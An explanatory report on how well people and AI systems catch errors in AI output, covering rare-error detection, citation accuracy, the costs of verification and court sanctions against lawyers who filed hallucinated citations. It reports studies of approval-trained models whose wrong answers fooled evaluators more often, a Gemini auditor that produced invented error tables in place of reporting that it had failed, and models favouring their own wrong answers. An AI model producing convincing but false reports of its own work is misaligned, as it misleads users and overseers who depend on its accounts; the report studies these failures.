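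Adding more readers can increase the number of misses. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each person is more likely to miss a target than to see it, most of the group will usually miss it too.

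The same arithmetic applies to proofreading an AI's answer. Suppose three people read it independently, and each catches a subtle fabrication 29% of the time, as in the experiment with general questions. A majority of them will catch it only 20% of the time. But if they check whatever any one of them doubts, they will catch it 64% of the time, at the price of more false alarms. An organisation that wants a second reader to help should therefore act on a single objection. (In practice the readers would share many blind spots, so 64% is optimistic.)

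It is less clear how far the rare-target effect applies to AI text. Most of the experiments involve pictures, and a false date doesn't differ visibly from a true one as a weapon does from a hairdryer. Caruso and colleagues also found that people's threshold shifted more when they learned after every item whether they had been right. In some classification tasks by other researchers, people without feedback instead became readier to report a category as it grew rarer. Chatbot users often never find out whether an answer was true, so the effect may be weaker for them. However, the students who classified blood cells missed half of the rare targets without any feedback during the main task, although they had practised with feedback and knew how rare the targets were.

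### An example with 1,000 details

In a hypothetical AI-written report, 20 of 1,000 details, such as names, dates and figures, are false. A careful reader who looks nothing up flags 70% of the false details and 10% of the true ones.

| | False | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 98 | 112 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 882 | 888 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The reader has a good detection rate and a low false-alarm rate, but only 14 of the 112 flags, or one in eight, are right. True details outnumber false ones by 49 to 1, so the low false-alarm rate still produces 98 wrong flags.

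The reading still helped the reader choose what to check. Checking the 112 flagged details turns up 14 errors, if the check itself never fails, while checking 112 at random would turn up about two. Of the details the reader didn't flag, 0.7% are false, compared with 2% of all the details. Whether the six remaining errors are acceptable depends on what they are, which the reader can't know because those details seemed fine.

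If the reader gets tired of looking up details that turn out to be true and starts to flag only the more suspicious ones, the false-alarm rate might fall from 10% to 2%. On a standard model of such judgments, the detection rate would then fall from 70% to about 40%, assuming the reader's sensitivity stays the same. The reader would flag about 28 details, 8 of them correctly, and miss 12 errors, twice as many as before. The reader may still feel more skilled, because more than a quarter of the flags now reveal an error.

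### Whether better models make the remaining errors harder to catch

There are two reasons to expect readers to catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. As errors become rarer, readers may demand more evidence before they object, as baggage screeners do. And if developers remove the obvious errors first, the remaining ones will be subtler on average. In the experiment with general questions, readers detected 53% of gross fabrications and 29% of subtle ones. At those rates, they would catch 41% of the errors in a text with ten of each kind. If a better model left two gross errors and eight subtle ones, they would catch 34%, even though neither kind had become harder to spot.

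Training may also make individual errors more convincing. Wen and colleagues measured how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers people approve of.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
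| Questions, with general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with two simple tests standing in for a human check | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved of their answers more often. The evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. They still used the full three minutes on questions, and they spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the evaluators' tests.

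Ordinary users may supply the same kind of reward without meaning to. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, participants could click "like" or "dislike" on each answer, and they liked 52% of the subtle fabrications. A developer that trained a model on such clicks would often reward false answers.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Those models became more accurate, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that rewarding approval caused the harm, and that a model can improve without becoming more misleading. The experiments used small models from 2023 and evaluators who had little time, so they show that the effect can happen but not how large it is in current products.

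Other evidence points against a steady decline in people's ability to catch errors. Programmers who often delegated work to AI agents did no worse than those who rarely did, which suggests that regular use of good tools does not always make people careless. The programmers also fixed 27.8% of hidden defects in the first half of the session and 51.4% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had fared. Some of that gain may have come from practice, but it suggests that people can improve when they learn what they missed. Nahar and colleagues expected newer models to be only slightly more convincing than GPT-3.5, because earlier research on fake news had found diminishing gains from larger models. That research used GPT-2, a very old model, so the prediction deserves little weight.

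Readers probably catch a smaller share of the errors that better models make, but they may still miss fewer errors in total. If a better model cut the false details in the 1,000-detail report from 20 to 5, a reader who caught only 40% of those 5 would miss 3, compared with 6 before. Even a reader who caught none would miss only 5.

The total number of missed errors could rise if people used the better model for more things. Someone who read three times as many details because the model had become so reliable would miss 9 errors instead of 6. They might also start relying on it for questions where a mistake does more harm, such as the dose of a medicine, when its errors had become hardest to notice.

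## What checking an answer involves and what it costs

Readers who don't look anything up miss many fabricated details, so a user who needs an answer to be right has to check it against outside evidence. Checking often takes far longer than the model took to write the answer. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that the user may have to read original sources, reproduce a result or consult another expert, and that this work is slow even when the answer is correct.

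### The steps of a check

A thorough check has six steps, and each can go wrong.

1. Split the answer into claims. A claim that nobody separates out never gets checked. In the invented passage about Halversted, "more nitrate than the law allowed" depends on the legal limit in 1987, which is easy to overlook next to the figure of 38%.
2. Choose the claims that matter, meaning those that would do harm if they were false. People tend to pick the ones that look doubtful instead.
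3. Find independent evidence. Ten web pages may all repeat one mistake, and a language model may have written some of them.
4. Confirm that each cited source exists. A failed search or a dead link doesn't prove that it is invented.
5. Confirm that the source supports the claim. It may cover only half of the claim, or concern a different year or place.
6. Look for what the answer leaves out. If Ellingsen tested only shallow wells, the article could contain the 38% and the passage would still give the wrong idea of the town's water. Nothing in the passage points to the gap, so the checker has to read more of the source or already know the subject.

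The error rate also depends on how a checker splits an answer into claims. One checker may count a long sentence as a single false claim, while another finds three true claims and one false one in the same sentence. In *Mycelium*, a review of tests for hallucination detectors, Belikova and Rykov (2026) therefore warn against treating results as interchangeable when the answers were split in different ways.

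### Real sources that do not support the claim

Users are especially likely to skip the fifth step, because a working link to a page on the right subject looks like confirmation. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with linked citations. Software matched each link to the sentences it appeared to support and fetched the page. An AI judge then assessed whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts. The results for four of the models follow.

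| Model | Links that worked | Pages on the right topic | Claims the page supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The support figures are probably too low. When a link came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every preceding sentence without a link, including some it may not have been meant to cover. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. Other tests give different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system reached only 65% for citation quality. Today's leading models are newer than most of those tested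 and may do better. But even at 94%, a report with 50 citations would contain about three that do not support their claims.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on models' tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. More than 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suggest that the models mixed up facts from the many pages they had read. A long list of sources therefore doesn't show that a report is accurate.

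Some of the real sources an AI cites are off topic. *BizSage* (2026) reports that about 40% of the valid citations from one AI research agent, InternAgent-1.5, came from unrelated fields. A user who checked only that the titles existed would have accepted all of these citations.

Partial support is harder to notice. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs an AI checker to treat a source that supports only one component of a claim as partial support, a rule human checkers could use too. If Ellingsen's article gave the 38% but took it from a 1982 survey, it would support the figure but not the date.

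### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth doing if:

chance of error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose a check costs $30 and finds 90% of serious errors. If an answer has a 2% chance of containing a serious error, and that error would cost $5,000, the check saves 0.02 × 0.9 × $5,000 = $90 on average, so it is worth doing. If the error would cost only $500, the check saves $9 on average and is not worth doing. The check breaks even when the error would cost about $1,670.

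Catching an error can save less than the full loss it would have caused, since correcting it takes work and somebody might have caught it later anyway. The loss can also fall on someone other than the user, such as a client or patient. A user who counts only their own losses will then check too little.

The chance of error is usually the hardest number to find, because developers rarely publish error rates for ordinary use. If it could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, the check on the $5,000 answer saves between $22.50 and $225, and the user cannot tell whether to spend the $30. The rule is most useful when the stakes are clearly high or clearly low. The check is worth doing at either error rate if the possible loss is $100,000, and at neither if it is $100.

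Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out whether to check a draft and for how long. In the model, a draft contains at most one serious error, and V minutes of checking find it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. If a missed error takes up c minutes later and a found one takes R minutes to repair, checking saves time on average only when the error rate is above κ ÷ (c − R). With κ = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, the threshold is about 0.85%.

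Above the threshold, a worker who knows the error rate should keep checking until only 0.85% of drafts still contain an undetected error. That figure is the same whether the AI gets 5% or 30% of its drafts wrong, so a better AI saves the worker time but doesn't reduce the errors that get through. Those fall only when the AI becomes so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile. The exact result depends on the assumptions, and Lijo finds that it holds only approximately if the worker stops at the first error.

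Underestimating the error rate wastes more time than overestimating it. In the same example, if the true rate is above 8.5%, a worker who believes it is a tenth of that saves about 12 minutes of work per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall, once the missed errors are counted. A worker who overestimates it tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. Showing that a model no longer needs checking also takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

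### How much of the saved time checking uses up

In *GDPval*, an OpenAI test based on real work from 44 occupations, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task unaided and 109 minutes, worth about $86, to assess a model's attempt (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). These averages cover 220 tasks. GPT-5 produced its attempts 90 times faster than the experts, but graders rated them better than the expert's own work only 39% of the time. If an expert reviews one attempt and redoes the task from scratch whenever the attempt isn't better, the work goes 1.12 times faster than without AI. Letting the model try repeatedly raises this to 1.39 times. With the weaker GPT-4o, reviewing a single attempt and redoing the task when needed was slower than working unaided, at 0.87 times the speed.

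These calculations underrate the model, because a draft that is worse than an expert's can still be usable or need only a small repair. Lijo calculates that if every failed draft took no time to fix, GPT-5 would make the work 3.56 times faster. Newer models should come closer to that limit. If experts accepted 80% of drafts, the same formula would give a speedup of about 2.1. Even a perfect model that answered instantly could not make the work more than 3.7 times faster while each review took 109 minutes. The review times come from people grading drafts for a test, and a professional who had to sign the result might take longer.

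Studies of people at work usually record total time, so they don't show how much was spent on checking. In the best-known example, run in early 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. Lijo reports that in a follow-up later that year, nine returning programmers were about 18% faster with it. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) finds that workers who had used generative AI in the past week spent 3.8% less time working on average. About half saved almost nothing and a few took longer, which the paper attributes to learning, prompting and coordination, not specifically to checking.

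*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) gives more direct evidence that doubting an AI's answers takes time. In the last round of questions about short videos, people with a helpful AI were 15.1% faster than people without AI, but those whose AI misled them were 1.5% slower. With long videos, people were 37.1% faster with the helpful AI and 24.1% faster with the misleading one. The paper suggests that some participants became suspicious and stopped to verify the answers.

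A large time saving can also mean that people checked too little. Lijo cites an experiment in which consultants did a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without AI, but only 60% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without AI. By Lijo's calculation, using the AI saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

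### Links, confidence scores and highlighting

A linked citation saves the user from searching for a source, but the user still has to read it. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) concludes that citations can hide errors from human evaluators, so a link may also discourage users from reading the source. A link to the exact passage would probably help more than a link to a forty-page document, since the user could compare the passage directly with the AI's claim.

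Displays of the model's confidence are meant to show users which parts of an answer to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could search the web and open links. One group saw only the answers, while the others also saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words.

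None of the displays reliably made people more accurate. Word shading made them agree with the AI more often, perhaps because the unshaded words looked safe. Scores for each step led them to do less outside checking. The single score lowered their confidence in their own answers without making them agree with the AI more. The answers came from GPT-4o mini, an old model, and each display used a different method of estimating uncertainty, so better estimates might have helped more. But the result for step scores suggests a danger that people treat a confidence score as a replacement for evidence.

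Highlighting could still save effort if users looked up the marked passages. For *SpanUQ* (2026), human annotators judged 2,000 short passages that software had already rated for uncertainty. They judged 77.7% of the 291 high-uncertainty passages wrong (about 226), along with 8.6% of the rest (about 147). A user who checked only the marked 15% of the text would find about 60% of the errors, four times as many as by checking 15% at random, but would miss the 40% in passages that the software had rated as fairly certain.

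### AI models as checkers

A second model can check an answer in seconds, and checking a fact from memory seems to be easier for a model than recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it gave the right score half the time. When they showed it a score and asked whether the score was correct, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones.

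That is useful for settling a dispute between two scores, but less useful for checking a long answer that is mostly right. If 20 of 1,000 claims were false, a checker with these rates would flag about 18 of the false claims and 196 of the true ones.

Real conversations are harder to check than basketball scores. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) had six openly available models judge 800 chatbot replies from 2023. People had marked 31% of the replies as containing hallucinations. The model that found the most caught 72% of these, but it also flagged about 28% of the sound replies. Majority votes among several models did no better than the best single model, apparently because the models made the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues found a similar overlap between models from different companies. On stock-market data, GPT-5.4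 and Gemini 3 Flash were wrong on the same items more than twice as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Current models are better than those in either study, but agreement between two of them will still be weaker evidence than it appears if they learned from similar text.

AI checkers do much better when they can check the evidence. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short business briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, and let it look up the original figures one line at a time. When the model looked up all nine figures in a brief, it found every planted error.

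But the reviewer often looked nothing up. Lijo's instructions counted a full check as 27 minutes and a missed error as 600 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, 30%, it let no errors through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. The reviewer had applied the rule sensibly to a false rate. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified did not help, so a deployer should probably leave unproven claims about the writer's reliability out of the reviewer's instructions altogether.

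#### An auditor that invented its findings

A checker can also report errors that don't exist. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, a reversed claim and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". They asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers. It found 3 of 6 errors when given one paper at a time, 18 of 30 in two small batches, and 4 of 144 in the final stage, with 48 papers.

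When the model failed to process the 48 papers, it returned neat tables of errors, with page numbers and reasons, instead of reporting the failure. Many of the entries were invented, such as "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", in imitation of the kind of error the model was searching for. The format of these tables did not distinguish them from the earlier, partly correct ones.

Parekh and colleagues describe this as a collapse at large batch sizes, but the 48 papers came in batches of eight, and one of the small batches had seven. Batch size alone is therefore unlikely to explain it. The model had to fetch every paper from a web address and may have failed to open them, which Parekh and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out. They also tested only one model, on its free tier, with a single run at each stage. The danger for a user is much the same either way, because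 the model produced a convincing audit of papers it may never have opened.

Parekh and colleagues recommend searching the original document for the exact text of each reported error. This takes little effort and would have exposed the squirrel at once, but it doesn't reveal errors that the auditor missed. A deployer could estimate how many the auditor misses by planting a few known errors in every batch and counting how many it finds. The planted errors should be plausible, since Gemini found 75% of the absurd phrases in the first two stages but only half of the reversed claims.

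### Automated detectors

Automated detectors are programs that score an answer for signs of hallucination, often without looking anything up. Many do very well on tests in which a language model wrote false answers on request. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) tried a simple method that compares the wording of a question with that of a true and a false answer, then picks the closer answer as the true one. On a popular test with model-written false answers, it was right 88–97% of the time, depending on the software. On 212 false answers that a person had made up from memory, it was right 69–78% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%.

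The method also scored only 73–76% on false answers that Claude wrote to the same 212 questions, so the drop isn't specific to human errors. The false answers in the popular test seem to differ from the true ones in wording far more than most errors do. In Marín's example, "Sydney" and "Canberra" fit a question about the capital of Australia equally well, so a program that compares only wording can't tell which is true. Since one person wrote all the human answers, the exact percentages could change with other writers.

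In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found a similar problem in a much larger comparison of 22 detection methods. Four of their six test collections put the true and the false answer into the same prompt. On one of these, a crude text comparison scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On a collection of answers that models had written freely from supplied documents, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Two methods that learn from a model's internal activity reached about 0.91 on another collection of freely written answers, so detection is sometimes possible, but users of commercial chatbots have no access to that activity.

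Detectors trained on artificial errors can also catch real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes a detector trained on artificial errors in reviews of scientific papers. On 1,161 real reviews, it found all 20 hallucinations but had a false-alarm rate of 22.1%, or about 250 false alarms, so only one flag in 14 was right. Even so, an editor who read only the flagged reviews would have found all 20 errors by reading fewer than a quarter of the total.

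Other detectors ask the model the same question many times and measure how much its answers vary. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) found that the accuracy of these methods varied widely between models and question sets, and that combining several scores gave steadier results. Deployers should therefore test a detector on their own documents before relying on it.

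### Asking the same model again

Many users check an answer by asking the chatbot whether it is sure. The reply is weak evidence because it draws on the same training as the first answer. If the model learned a wrong date, it will probably confirm that date. In *SpanUQ*, many of the errors in passages rated as certain were claims the model had repeated every time it answered. A model may also confirm outdated facts. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but often confirmed the old one as well.

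Models may also be too lenient toward their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, had six models judge answers without being told which model had written them. On average, they favoured their own answers more strongly when those answers were wrong. One explanation is that whatever led a model to a wrong answer also makes that answer look right when the model checks it. This seems more likely than a general preference for their own work, since *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that 8 of 20 models favoured their own output, 9 favoured other models' output, and 3 showed almost no bias. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) cites surveys that found no consensus that models can reliably correct themselves without outside information.

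A made-up example shows how little a confirmation adds. Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being false, and the model confirms 95% of its true answers and 60% of its false ones. If the model confirms this answer, the chance that it is false falls only to 6.6%, which is a poor reason to skip looking it up. A check against outside evidence that passed 95% of true answers and 10% of false ones would reduce that chance to 1.2%. If the model instead retracts the answer, the chance that it was false rises to 47%, which is a good reason to look it up.

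## Professional duties to check AI output

People who rely on a false answer in their private lives usually bear the consequences themselves, but a lawyer, doctor or consultant who does so at work can harm a client, a patient or a court. Professional rules therefore require them to check their work, regardless of a chatbot's terms of use. Law has by far the best-documented cases, because lawyers have a motive to find mistakes in their opponents' filings, judges can look up the cited authorities, and courts publish their decisions.

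### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", they believe that evidence supports its factual claims and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. Delaware and Florida have similar rules for their own courts.

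The test is whether the lawyer took reasonable care, and good faith alone is no defence. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSPOT.COM Inc*, a federal judge in Pennsylvania explained that courts can sanction lawyers for negligence, including for what they should have known (Kearney, 2026). Courts have turned this into something close to a duty to check every citation. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeal court held that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that they exist. According to The Florida Bar, the same court saw no need for a special rule on AI, because Rule 11 already covered invented cases.

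The best-known example is Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. In 2023 the claimant's lawyers, whose research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, used ChatGPT instead and filed a brief citing at least six decisions that did not exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such incidents, records that the lawyers at first stood by the decisions and submitted copies of them, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly for citing the fake decisions and partly for defending them. He also made them write to every judge named on an invented opinion.

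The American Bar Association gave broader guidance in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. The opinion is advisory, though many states base their professional rules on the association's models. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts need not reread them all if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set and found it accurate. Before submitting anything to a court, however, the lawyer must review the AI's output, including the citations and analysis, and correct its errors. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge for the time this takes.

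The contracts and the court filing illustrate two different duties. A professional who must check every statement breaches that duty by leaving one unchecked, even if the statement is true. If the duty is only to take reasonable care, the professional can check a sample or trust a tool with a good record, and missing a false statement is not necessarily a breach. Lawyers can meet the stricter duty for citations because a brief might cite thirty cases, all of which they can look up in a database. Meeting it doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a lawyer can read a decision carefully and still misinterpret it.

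Sampling gives less assurance than it may seem to. A lawyer who checks 30 contract summaries and finds no errors can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 10%. That may be enough to decide which contracts to read first, but hardly enough to advise a client that none of them contains a penalty clause.

England's High Court set out a similar duty in Ayinde (2025), a judgment on two cases involving invented authorities. Lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. The duty covers advice to clients as well as court documents, so it goes further than Rule 11, and it also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. In one of the two cases, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist. The court referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators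 but did not start contempt proceedings. It said guidance alone was not enough and called for practical measures from the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers.

According to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), the claimants' briefs in an American dispute over a family winery contained 15 invented cases and eight fabricated quotations, and one of the clients may have helped to generate them. The court in Oregon found that the lawyers had taken no steps to check the citations with an ordinary legal database.

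### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, the French lawyer who runs the database, counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He leaves out mere allegations, apart from a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Vaquill AI (2026) reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

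Most of the American cases do not involve lawyers. In *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Association*, a Florida appeal decided in August, Rothstein-Youakim (2026) counted 497 US cases in the database in which lawyers had relied on hallucinations, about a third of the October total. The others presumably involve mainly people who represented themselves. Rule 11 applies to them too, although they have no legal training and often no subscription to a legal database.

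The count covers decisions, so a filing with one invented case adds as much to the total as a pair of briefs with 46 errors. It leaves out errors that nobody noticed and errors that lawyers corrected before a judge wrote about them. It therefore can't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain errors.

### When several lawyers sign

A lawyer from another state usually needs a local lawyer to join the case and co-sign the filings. Judges rely on local counsel to make sure the visiting lawyer follows the court's rules, but local counsel often trusts the visiting lawyer to have checked the citations.

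In the Pennsylvania case, a New York firm drafted a motion with at least eight false citations. The senior lawyer, Yen-Yi Anderson, had asked a new law clerk to confirm every citation and had been assured that this was done. The clerk had used AI tools from the legal research company LexisNexis. When Anderson later asked where each citation came from, the clerk gave explanations that two AI detectors also classified as machine-written. Local counsel, Jeffrey Goldin, signed the motion without reading the cases it cited.

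Anderson argued that it was reasonable to rely on a recent graduate of a well-known law school. Judge Kearney disagreed, because a signature means the lawyer has applied their own judgment, and also criticised Anderson for firing the clerk rather than using the mistake as a lesson. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that Anderson had to pay the fine to a nonprofit legal service. Goldin paid nothing, which eDiscovery Today's *Case Citation Hallucinations Lead to Different Sanctions for Each Lawyer* (2026) attributes to Goldin promptly acknowledging the error, completing a course and taking other remedial steps.

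In *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, June 2026), a contract dispute, the city's lawyers cited four invented cases and their opponents cited two. All four lawyers learned of the problem only when the judge ordered them to explain it, so neither side can have warned the other. One local lawyer had discussed the drafts with the visiting lawyer but never checked the citations. The other had let the visiting lawyer add his signature to documents he had not read.

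In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility.

| Case in 2026 | Other lawyers | Local counsel |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, January | $4,000 | No fine; must circulate the ruling and a new AI policy |
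| Mississippi, June | Fines of $2,500 and $3,500; two-year ban from the court's cases | Fines of $1,000 each; removal from the case |
| Delaware, November | $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers | No sanction |

Judges in these cases treated the failure to check as a breach by everyone who signed, but punished the people who introduced the errors more heavily. This seems fair, since the drafter knows that a passage came from a machine and the co-signer may not. But it gives local counsel a fairly weak reason to read the cases a filing cites. Judges don't always divide the blame this way. Kearney cites an earlier case in which the lawyer who had secretly used ChatGPT paid $3,000, while the co-counsel who signed paid $10,000. The co-counsel's firm normally checked work from other firms but skipped the check this time because it knew the drafter well.

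Clients can suffer too, even if they did nothing wrong. The Mississippi judge cancelled the trial, removed all four lawyers, and gave both clients 60 days to find new ones. In another case, according to American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a court made both the clients and their lawyers compensate the other side for the delay.

### Real cases cited for false law

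A lawyer can confirm that every cited case exists and still file a brief full of errors. In the Florida appeal, Kenneth Keefe's amended brief contained at least 31 hallucinations. In each, he cited or quoted a real case for something that is not in it. He cited a decision about whether a houseboat qualified for Florida's homestead exemption, which protects a person's home from most creditors, as authority on good-faith purchases of property. He also repeatedly cited a two-page opinion for rules on ratification, though the word does not appear in it.

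The opposing bank pointed out two of these misused cases in its reply. Keefe then filed another brief with 15 more hallucinations, including a nonexistent case. The bank may have noticed more than it mentioned, but the judges documented all 46. In the Pennsylvania case, too, the opponent flagged only one false quotation, and the court had already found eight errors. Opponents have an incentive to look for mistakes, but these cases show that they may not report most of them to the court.

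The Florida judges ordered Keefe to file a copy of every cited case with the supporting passage highlighted. Any lawyer could do the same before filing to check that each source exists and supports the claim. Keefe didn't respond for more than a month. The court struck the two briefs and allowed new ones with verified citations, and his clients then lost on the merits. Rothstein-Youakim fined Keefe $1,000 for the misuse of AI and $500 for the late response, made him pay the bank's legal fees for answering the amended brief, and referred him to the state bar. He may not charge any of this to his clients.

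Wholly invented cases get most publicity, but the Florida opinion quotes another court's warning that subtler inaccuracies may do more harm in the long run because lawyers and judges are less likely to notice them. Specialist research tools make such errors too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which tools that retrieve documents before answering hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools have probably improved since, but lawyers still have to read the retrieved documents.

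#### The correction that kept the false law

In January 2026, Richard Rollo, the plaintiffs' lawyer in a Delaware dispute over the advance payment of legal fees, filed a brief with fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and false statements of law. Two days after the other side pointed them out, he was defending a corrected version in which the false statements were harder to find. The judge, Will (2026), found in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that he had deleted the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements.

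For example, the corrected brief still cited a 2002 decision for the idea that people who manage a company on others' behalf usually share its financial interests. The decision is about the use of company money for personal benefit and does not contain that idea. A reader can catch a false quotation by searching the decision for its exact words, but once the quotation marks are gone, the reader has to understand the whole decision to see that the statement is unsupported.

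Rollo complained that the other side should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will replied that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations. Rollo also could not blame the paralegal who had reviewed the brief, because lawyers cannot delegate the duty to check.

Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) that Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool he had used, which the firm had not approved for general use. In the final decision, on 13 November, Will ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not require a course on AI ethics, since he had already taken several and led training himself.

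Under Delaware's rule, a law firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations. Will excused Rollo's firm because its policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed AI training before he filed the brief. Firms therefore have a good reason to adopt such policies, which can protect them even when they fail to prevent an error. In Mississippi, one of the drafters had ignored a similar policy at her own firm, and the judge treated this as evidence of bad faith.

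Judges can also misuse AI. Brinsa describes a bill introduced in New York in November that would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly use material fabricated legal authority in a ruling. The bill also covers false descriptions of real decisions, so a judge could not avoid it by paraphrasing instead of quoting.

### Ignorance and missing warnings

None of the courts in these cases accepted a developer's failure to warn as an excuse, or blamed the developer. Keefe said he had not fully understood that AI could invent citations. Kathleen Wilson, a drafter in Mississippi, told the court that she did not know what a hallucinated case was. The judge did not believe her, and the Florida judges found it unbelievable that a practising lawyer could plead ignorance after three years of publicity.

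The judges based this mainly on news coverage, legal training and earlier decisions, so the developer's disclosures made little difference. A clearer notice on the screen might have helped Wilson avoid the error, but its absence would not have excused her. Rule 11 requires the lawyer to take reasonable care. Whether the developer should have done more is a separate question that a lawyer might raise in a suit against the company.

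Using a tool made for lawyers did not help either. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) notes that the false citations in the Pennsylvania case came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools". In Mississippi, the city's lead lawyer, Kathryn Williams, had used software that a Houston designer built for the states where her firm usually worked. She first told the judge that Mississippi was not one of those states, then that it was. The judge found that she knew of the limitation and acted in bad faith by using the software anyway.

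Williams also argued that her statements of law were correct even though the cases were not real. Other lawyers have tried this defence, and the judge quoted an Alabama court that called such a result "a stroke of pure luck". Leniency for lucky guesses would encourage lawyers who already feel sure of the law to skip the check. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin said that some lawyers still win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits, and Rollo's clients also won.

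Lawyers who admit AI errors have fared far better than those who plead ignorance. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware declined to sanction a lawyer who had quickly disclosed AI errors and taken full responsibility. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who told a court that false quotations came from a draft he had filed by mistake, but did not reveal that AI had produced them. The Justice Department's internal investigators found that he had intentionally violated his duty of candour.

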